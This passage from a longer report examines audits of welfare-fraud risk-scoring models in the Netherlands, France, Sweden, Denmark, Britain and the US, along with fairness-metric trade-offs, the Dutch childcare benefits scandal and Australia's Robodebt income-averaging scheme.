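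Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in America and 4.2 in Britain, while British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly. The British participants earned 3p for each close guess, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the non-claimants' errors. Non-claimants who had claimed in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess detectably better.

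In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between two AI systems, with no option of a public servant. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to avoiding wrongful refusals, but claimants gave about half as much weight as non-claimants to speed, the benefit that governments most often advertise.

Participants came from a paid online panel, and all of their answers concerned imaginary claims. The software they judged decides entitlement, and someone who accepts a computer checking their rent and wages might still object to it judging how much they contributed that week.

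Some of the British participants read that a claimant could appeal the AI's decision to a public servant. They believed this, but the option to appeal had no detectable effect on their willingness to let the AI decide.

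## Audits of the models that flag welfare claims

Welfare agencies in several countries use models to choose which claims to check. Journalists, campaigners and a few governments have tested some of these models. All of them judge how suspicious a claim is, not how much the claimant contributes.

### Getting hold of a model

An auditor who has a model's source code can see which facts it uses and how its designers trained it. An auditor who also has the trained model can enter invented claimants and compare their scores. To count wrongful flags, the auditor also needs the results of the checks that followed, broken down by group.

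Agencies seldom release all of this. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and the Dutch city of Rotterdam released the most. Over about a year, the city handed over the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and eventually the trained model. It refused to share the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the file that drew the charts accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, of roughly 12,700 people. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most local governments are far less forthcoming.

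Amsterdam complied at once when Lighthouse Reports asked for similar material in 2023. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests on the real data and returned the totals. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, which keeps claimants' files private. But the reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

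### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to estimate how likely each recipient was to be breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. In some cases inspectors checked bank statements, and in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Small mistakes could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

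In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how the Lighthouse team and *Wired* magazine analysed the model. It used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on traits such as physical appearance. The city had trained it on people it had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The city had picked some of these people at random, but it had investigated others because of anonymous tips or in sweeps of one kind of claimant, such as all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. The model therefore learned partly from the city's past choices about whom to suspect.

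The reporters compared the scores of actual groups, such as parents and non-parents. They also copied the whole dataset, changed one fact for everybody, and scored both copies. The two methods could give very different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall, but making everyone a parent of one child put only 1.09 times the expected number above the threshold. Most of the parents' disadvantage came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

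| Group more likely to be flagged | Compared with | How much more likely | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.2 times | One fact or set of facts changed |
| Women | Men | 1.25 times | One fact or set of facts changed |
| People with money troubles | People without them | More than 2 times | Actual people |
| Mothers with money troubles | Men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times | One fact or set of facts changed |
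| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 times | One fact or set of facts changed |

Age affected the model's scores most, and the youngest people scored highest. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the scores for that group were based on very little data.

Braun and colleagues never received the fraud labels, so they could measure whom the model suspected but not whether it was right about some groups more often than others. A higher score for one group might mean that its members broke the rules more often, or only that the city had investigated them more often.

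The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better at finding rule-breakers than choosing people at random. About 21% of people in a random sample had broken some rule, so if the model did as well in use, 1,000 people it chose would include about 315 rule-breakers, compared with 210 chosen by chance. The other 685 would have been investigated without having broken any rule. "Rule-breaking" was also a broad category, because the law requires people on welfare to report any change in their finances or living situation. The city said it chose this broad objective to find changes early, before people ran up large debts.

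The code for Rotterdam's model included a test for over-representation by sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city said similar internal checks later found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the inputs four times. It suspended the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds investigative reporting. In 2023 the city was working on a replacement but would not give reporters details.

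### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. Smart Check would decide, in place of caseworkers, which new welfare applications to send to investigators. More than half of the investigations that caseworkers had referred found no wrongdoing. City officials wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the safeguards for the city's model. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. It consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and tested for bias. It also published a description of the model in the Dutch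 government's Algorithm Register. The register's *Researchworthiness* entry sets out the steps after a flag. One employee would check whether the application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The entry mentions no way for applicants to see their own scores.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer facts and drop age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month officials had planned to start it, and they had no vote on it.

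The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Over half carried the label "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff applied the label subjectively.

City analysts first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts ran the same test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

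The analysts then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases worth investigating, and 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each labelled non-Western case as five-sixths of a case and each unlabelled one as one and a quarter gives 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled cases. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western cases. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the adjusted data, so the model is less likely to rely on facts that stand in for nationality. On the test data, wrongful flags became almost equally common among Western and non-Western applicants.

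Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain areas. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

In 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants.

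Some of the reversal could be chance. If the pilot wrongly flagged 150 people and equal numbers of men and women applied, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more about one time in five. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low for live use because so many of the training cases had been worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why the groups had changed places.

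Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it had hoped would save €2.4 million a year. Some staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

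### Why closing one gap can open another

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. Other measures led to different conclusions about the same model. The figures below are for the model before reweighting.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
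| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure except one. Its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch.

The measures conflict because the two groups had different shares of cases labelled worth investigating. The figures in the table imply that these were about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. For any group,

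false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × *c*

where the false positive rate is the share of people not worth investigating whom the model flags, *p* is the share of the group worth investigating, *d* is the share of flags that are wrong, and *c* is the share of cases worth investigating that the model catches. If *d* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates have to differ.

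Amsterdam could have raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants until it wrongly flagged 13.7% of them, the same share as for Dutch applicants. If half of the dropped flags had been right, the city would have lost 40 wrong flags and 40 right ones for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, leaving 450 flags, of which 137, or 30%, were wrong. The gap in the last row of the table would have grown from about 6 percentage points to 9. The false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch ones. Equalizing the false positive rates too would have meant dropping more flags, until only 27% of those on non-Dutch applicants were wrong. Under either threshold, the city would have treated identical applications differently according to nationality.

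When Amsterdam reweighted its data, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity also grew. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

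The argument over these measures intensified in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who later reviewed the design of the Rotterdam experiment, showed that a score cannot equalise across groups the false positive rate, the rate of missed cases and the share of flags that are wrong, unless the groups have the same underlying rate of what it predicts or the score makes no mistakes. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Amsterdam's pilot, however, was hardly more accurate than its caseworkers.

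All of these measures also depend on the caseworkers' labels being correct. If caseworkers were too quick to judge non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, some flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the 60% figure was too high.

### France, Sweden and Denmark

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored households since about 2010 to choose which ones to check for overpayments. It trained the model on checks of households picked at random, so the model did not learn from past suspicion as Rotterdam's did. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and reported in 2023 that low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score. Such households may have more errors in their files because their benefits depend on incomes that change often, but the poorest families then face the most checks. CNAF confirmed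 to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. It was still using the score in 2025, when campaigners were challenging it in court.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to score parents who claimed benefit for staying home with a sick child. In 2024 journalists analysed results held by a government inspectorate and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, while the country's data protection authority was investigating.

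Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Denmark's Udbetaling Danmark, which pays pensions and family benefits, was using up to 60 models. One looked for unusual living arrangements among people who said they were single, and another for ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty had only partial access, so it could not measure how often the models were wrong about each group. The agency rejected Amnesty's conclusions and kept its models. In all three countries, the agency chose what its model looked for, and claimants did not see their scores.

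### Britain's published figures

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions published bias figures for its Universal Credit advances model only after outside pressure. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, a committee of MPs later concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department agreed to publish its analysis.

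The results, published in July 2025, cover a year of requests. The Department for Work and Pensions gives two ratios for each group: how often the model referred people in that group to staff compared with a reference group, and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that an official refused the payment.

| Group | Reference group | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times as often | 1.21 times as often |
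| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The department treats it as a good sign if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, and for couples both are below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, even though staff found fraud in referred couples' requests only a quarter as often as in single people's.

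Amsterdam's measure gives a harsher result. Non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and their referrals were no more likely to be correct, so they were about 2.3 times as likely to have a request wrongly referred. People aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as people aged 35 to 44. For most people the harm was a day's delay, much milder than a home visit in Rotterdam.

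The department concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. It did not test for differences by sex or race, because fewer than 70% of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. It also had no data that matched the legal definition of disability.

In August 2026, the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, said it was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, based on classified information it was shown on a visit (IMA, 2026). If so, the gap must come from other characteristics correlated with nationality, which is the problem Amsterdam had tried to fix by reweighting.

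The model learned from past requests, and claimants do not see their scores. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The government set the objective, and has committed the department to £14.6 billion in gross savings from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31.

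That target also covers Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already on Universal Credit receive the right amount. A review can find that a claimant has been paid too much or too little, or has committed fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. *Targeted Case Review* also includes the report of a York Law School study on making the reviews fairer to claimants.

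In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of the referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said the department does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK reported that the department was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all decisions. The reply and the report are compatible if a review does not count as a fraud investigation, but a claimant may not notice the difference, since a review can also uncover fraud. The fairness figures published in 2025 cover only the advances model.

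### A budget rule as the objective

In the United States, the 2025 budget law will charge states with high error rates in food assistance a share of their benefit costs. The share is 5% for error rates between 6% and 8%, 10% for rates from 8% up to 10%, and 15% above that. A state that pays $1 billion a year in benefits would owe $150 million with an error rate of 10.1%, but $100 million with a rate of 9.9%. Correcting a few errors near a boundary can therefore save a state far more than the value of those errors. At the 2025 error rates, 35 states could have to pay, according to figures cited by Blake.

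Nevada spent about $1 million on a risk-scoring system from the company SAS. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same technology and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning, a decision that seven members of Congress questioned, calling the technology relatively unproven.

SAS says its system helped Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. Michigan's tool found $150,000 in potential errors across 17,500 reviews, or less than $9 per review. These figures come from the states and the vendor, and they measure dollars, not the number of people affected. Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays, though wrongful denials would not show up in its error rate.

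States mostly train their models on the same federal audits used to calculate the error rate, so the models learn to find the errors that cost the state money. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that staff make every eligibility decision. These staff receive the flags and scores, but Blake mentions no state that shows them to the affected families.

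## The Dutch childcare benefits inquiries

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-documented case of how an agency can treat people after a model flags them, which audits like those in Rotterdam and Amsterdam don't show. For more than a decade the tax office, which also pays benefits, wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. DutchNews (2025) counts about 40,000 such parents, many with foreign or dual nationality. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

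The tax office had used a risk model since 2013 to estimate how likely an application was to be wrong. The model did not assess what parents contributed. Official investigations have documented the model in enough detail to compare it with the other causes.

### A benefit paid before anyone checked it

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the share as 33.3% for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income ones. Parents report their expected income, hours and fees, and the tax office pays an advance. It works out the correct amount after the year ends, and parents repay any excess.

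The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, describes this design in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its July 2020 report on how the tax office used applicants' nationality. The office had to pay within eight weeks, before it could check much, and usually reclaimed money long afterwards. Politicians chose this arrangement when they set up the system. Parents were responsible for the accuracy of everything they submitted, so they carried the risk of every mistake.

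Paying first and checking later also made fraud easy. From 2011 the tax office focused increasingly on preventing it, partly because of political choices. Pressure to stop fraud grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

According to Amnesty International, the tax office also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Money recovered thus served as a proxy for fraud prevented, even when it came from honest parents rather than gangs. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that this gave officials a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

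### What the model did

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began investigating after a tip in April 2017. It demanded documents from the tax office four times, visited its offices twice, questioned staff and obtained eight of the model's scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019.

The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect past applications. The model compared each new application, and each change to an existing one, with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. A scorecard gave points for each indicator, and the total became a score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month by hand. In another account, the tax office said staff checked more or less everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.

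The official who opened the file could not see which indicators had raised the score. During the review, the tax office could withhold the advance and ask the parents for documents. If everything was in order, it paid the arrears. The head of the benefits department said the purpose was to catch errors before parents ran up large debts.

On paper, a high score only delayed payment, but a delay could be serious. A family with childcare fees of €1,000 a month and a 96% benefit would have to find another €960 a month while it waited. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing or which fact was wrong often got no answer. Officials who received a flag without an explanation may not have known either.

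One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The head of the department said that not being Dutch raised the risk but was never enough by itself for a high score. A foreign parent's entitlement depends on whether they live in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. The authority concluded that using citizenship was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since an applicant's citizenship changed the score.

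The tax office removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The office says it had used the indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm this only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the model's earlier training.

The model never used dual nationality as a risk factor, though news reports often say it did, including DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parent with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch. The tax office did keep unnecessary records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which was also unlawful. In July 2017 it told the authority that it had no such records and did not select people by nationality. In April 2019 the head of the department admitted that this had not been entirely correct. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as Computable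 reported.

### How small mistakes became large debts

Amnesty International found that the tax office could reclaim a family's whole childcare benefit if the parents had not paid their full share of the costs, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract. Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €11,520, and the parents owe the childcare centre the other €480. If they paid only €400, they would have to repay the full €11,520, which is 144 times the €80 shortfall. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about €4,000, because it had received less, so the harshest penalties fell on the families with the least money.

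The law required the tax office to recover the full amount due and gave it no explicit power to ask for less. The office treated the whole benefit as wrongly paid even when parents had made only a small mistake, so an accurate check did not protect them.

Separately from the model, a team called Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) looked for organised fraud from 2013 to 2018, mostly by investigating childcare agencies and then the parents who used them. Its cases began with reports and suspicions about a group. In one investigation into suspected organised fraud, a report about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led the tax office to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found a 2013 order for monthly lists of applicants' nationalities, meant to reveal sudden rises in claims from one group. It could not establish how often anyone had run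 these searches because the tax office had deleted the results.

Parents who owed money could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The tax office refused this to anyone it had marked as acting with intent or gross negligence, leaving them the standard plan of 24 equal monthly instalments. For the family above, that is €480 a month, as much as it had been supposed to pay for childcare in a whole year. If parents fell behind, the tax office could take money from their wages or bank accounts, or seize their possessions.

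Officials were supposed to prove intent or gross negligence before applying the label, but for years they applied it automatically to people whose debt exceeded a set amount, which Amnesty International gives as €3,000. This treated a large debt as evidence of dishonesty, even though the repayment rule made debts large whatever the parent had done. Even the high-income family in the example would exceed the threshold. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label, and a later sample suggested that it was unjustified in about 94% of cases.

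Appeals did little to help parents, because the country's highest court for benefit cases, a division of the Council of State, accepted the strict recovery policy until 2019. Parents could lose even if they proved that their mistake was small. On 23 October 2019 the court changed its position and ruled that the law allowed the consequences for parents to be considered. Parliament has since amended the relevant article so that the tax office can take them into account.

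### How much harm would have occurred without the model

The best evidence for comparing the causes is *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022). The study analysed the tax office's records on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). It counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign or second nationality or had come to the Netherlands since 1989. It then compared how often the tax office had selected them and everyone else for four kinds of check.

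Besides the model and the CAF investigations, a rule picked out unusually large awards, and staff made checks when they settled the final amount. The institute also searched officials' notes for the label of intent or gross negligence. This search could miss some cases and wrongly include others.

| Check or label in 2014 | Foreign descent | Dutch descent | How much more often |
|---|---|---|---|
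| Risk model | 2.69% | 0.33% | 8 times |
| Rule for large awards | 2.63% | 0.48% | 5.5 times |
| CAF investigation | 1.05% | 0.07% | 15 times |
| Check of the final amount | 16.56% | 10.37% | 1.6 times |
| Any of the four checks | 21.38% | 11.03% | 1.9 times |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 3.25% | 0.48% | 7 times |

The institute reports odds ratios, which are slightly higher than most of the ratios in the last column. The gaps were smaller in 2018, when the model selected 0.91% of people of foreign descent and 0.16% of the others. They stayed much the same when the institute compared parents who used the same type of childcare, were of the same sex or had the same number of children. It did not compare parents with similar incomes, so poverty may explain part of the difference. It also did not measure how many of the selected applications were wrong. Under Dutch equal treatment law,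 the gaps were still large enough to require the tax office to prove that it had not discriminated.

In 2014 the model selected 1.43% of people with dual nationality and 0.43% of those without it, even though it treated Dutch citizens with a second passport as Dutch. Other indicators must have raised the scores of people with dual nationality, so removing the citizenship question would not have closed the gap.

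The percentages imply that about one recipient in eight was of foreign descent and that the model selected about 3,300 people in 2014, more than half of them of foreign descent. About 65,000 people went through at least one of the four checks, so the model selected about 5% of them. If everyone the tax office checked was equally likely to face a ruinous demand, the model accounted for a similarly small share of the harm.

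That could be an underestimate, because many checks of the final amount may have been routine, such as correcting the number of childcare hours. If checks of the final amount did no harm and the other three kinds of check were equally harmful, the model's share could be as high as 40%. Both figures probably overstate the harm the tax office would have prevented by dropping the model, because some of the same parents would have come up in another check and officials would have spent the time they saved on other files.

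The timing also indicates that much of the harm, and probably most of it, would have occurred without the model. The benefit began in 2005 and the model only in 2013, and DutchNews dates the stopped payments and full repayment demands from 2004 to 2019. The model added several thousand checks a year, which fell heavily on parents of foreign descent.

The repayment rule mattered most, because any of the checks could lead to a demand for the whole benefit. Without the rule, a parent whom the model had flagged over an €80 shortfall might have owed only €80. The courts accepted the rule for a long time, which left parents without a remedy, and the label made many debts impossible to pay. The CAF investigations covered only about 1,000 recipients in 2014, but they had the widest gap between the two groups of any of the four checks. Amnesty International, whose report focuses on the model, calls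 the model a small but important part of the scandal.

A payment for contribution could fail in the same way. If a fund cancelled a carer's income for a whole year because one timesheet lacked a signature, a perfectly accurate assessor would detect the omission, and the carer would still lose the income.

### Victims and compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, and those payments alone cost at least €570 million. About 70,000 children had also received compensation. Nearly half of the parents the government had recognised as victims by 2022 were born outside the Netherlands, according to national statistics office figures cited by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

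A flat payment reaches people quickly because officials do not have to calculate each family's losses, but it also goes to some people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents. The figure comes from the newspaper *NRC*, which spoke to seven people closely involved and saw internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, those payments would total €600 million. The alternative was to make genuine victims prove their case again to the government that had disbelieved them.

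Parents who lost more than the flat amount need an individual assessment, which has taken years. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), the government's 23rd progress report, officials have finished nearly all the full assessments. Payments for additional damage have sped up since a new route, MijnHerstel, opened last winter, more than five years after the original promise.

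Money does not repair all the harm. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, only recently came home from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files of all affected children placed in care, but in September it emerged that it would not do so for now.

The record is also incomplete. In August 2026 the cabinet expressed regret that it had not told parliament sooner that a "data vault" holding tens of millions of documents on the scandal had been found again, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026). Those documents could still change the account of who knew what and when.

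### The 2026 call to stop profiling

After the scandal, the government set up a commission on discrimination and racism, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. Its *Principes voor profilering*, published on 7 May 2026, examines how public bodies use data to decide whom to check. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI professor who led the work with Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University, explains its conclusions in UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission wants the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. It says a public body that later wants to use such a system should first show that the system works and does not discriminate.

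The commission's second example is the student finance agency DUO, which checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. It selected students with a migration background for these checks more often. A court had already stopped the government's SyRI risk-scoring system in 2020, and Rotterdam and Amsterdam had abandoned their models. The commission objects that politicians treat each case as an isolated incident and never discuss whether profiling is acceptable at all. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), the commission also complained that citizens often do not know that an agency is profiling them or what criteria it uses.

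The commission suggests replacing profiling with checks on random samples or, where possible, on everyone. Random selection would have been more even-handed. A random draw of 3,300 childcare benefit recipients in 2014 would have included about 400 people of foreign descent, instead of roughly 1,800.

Ghebreab goes further and says that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. This is doubtful if effectiveness means finding errors, since Rotterdam and Britain's welfare department both rated their own models well above random selection. His claim that agencies define success too narrowly, as the number of fraudsters caught, is more convincing. Random checks would also have left the repayment rule in place, so a parent the tax office picked at random would still have lost the whole benefit over a missing signature.

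The government has not committed to the proposals. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, it plans to respond jointly to them and to the commission's final report, which repeated the call to end data-driven profiling. On 10 June, Beckerman (2026) asked parliament in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* to instruct the government to carry out the recommendations.

The commission had earlier developed a test in which staff of a public body spend four group sessions looking for ways their own procedures could treat people unfairly. DutchNews (2026) reports that parliament wanted every public service to use it, but the home affairs minister refused to make it compulsory. Europe's main anti-racism monitor was somewhat more positive in March. Council of Europe's *The Netherlands* (2026) notes that Dutch risk profiling has had discriminatory effects, but also that the authorities have taken several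 measures to develop safeguards.

### Who set the objective and who could have changed it

Parliament passed the law that made parents responsible for every error. Successive cabinets chose to pay benefits in advance, cut the budgets of the agencies that ran them, and expected anti-fraud work to bring in money. The tax office's benefits department chose the indicators, the score that triggered a check, and the amount of debt that triggered the label. The officials who opened flagged files had no say in these decisions. The parents, who bore the consequences of errors, did not know that the model existed.

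The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry report on fraud policy, blames all three branches of government. The committee requested documents from the agencies, interviewed experts and witnesses in private, and held 40 public hearings under oath in autumn 2023. It concluded that officials had stopped distinguishing mistakes from fraud, that agencies had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that the courts had failed to protect them. It also criticised members of parliament for pressing for a tough approach, passing poor laws and failing to fix them. Members of parliament wrote the report, so their criticism of parliament carries some weight.

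The tax office, parliament and the judges could each have changed course earlier. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and the national ombudsman called the tax office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017. The tax office removed the citizenship indicator in an ordinary update of the model, which it could have done in any earlier year. Parliament could have amended the repayment article at any time. In October 2019 the judges found room for leniency in the same legislation that their court had been applying against parents for years.

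The inquiry recommended abolishing this system of benefits, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, and making the state legally accountable for discrimination. It also proposed moving the benefits court out of the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, and into the ordinary judiciary. The inquiry reported in February 2024 and warned that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place and that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

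## The Robodebt royal commission

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, harmed people in much the same way as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it used no trained model. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, estimated past overpayments by applying a fixed rule to tax records, then demanded the money back. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each.

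Robodebt judged whether people had been entitled to money they had already received. It did not judge their contribution, and it was separate from the system that requires Australian jobseekers to earn points through logged activity.

Most of the evidence comes from a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). A law blog reproduces much of the inquiry's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Labor promised the inquiry before the election and set it up once in government, and most of the ministers the inquiry criticised belonged to the previous government. But the commission quotes officials' emails and briefings at length, because witnesses gave it little direct evidence of what had happened.

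### How averaging created debts

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law reduced each payment according to what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to review the file. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records before claiming a debt.

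Under Robodebt, the department could claim a debt based only on a person's income total in tax records. Software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging. If the person did not disprove the result, the department treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and, with no earnings, receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, earnings of A$500 would reduce her payment by A$175. The department would therefore claim it had overpaid her by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she received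 benefits, a false debt of A$2,275. The scheme's 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$2,502.50.

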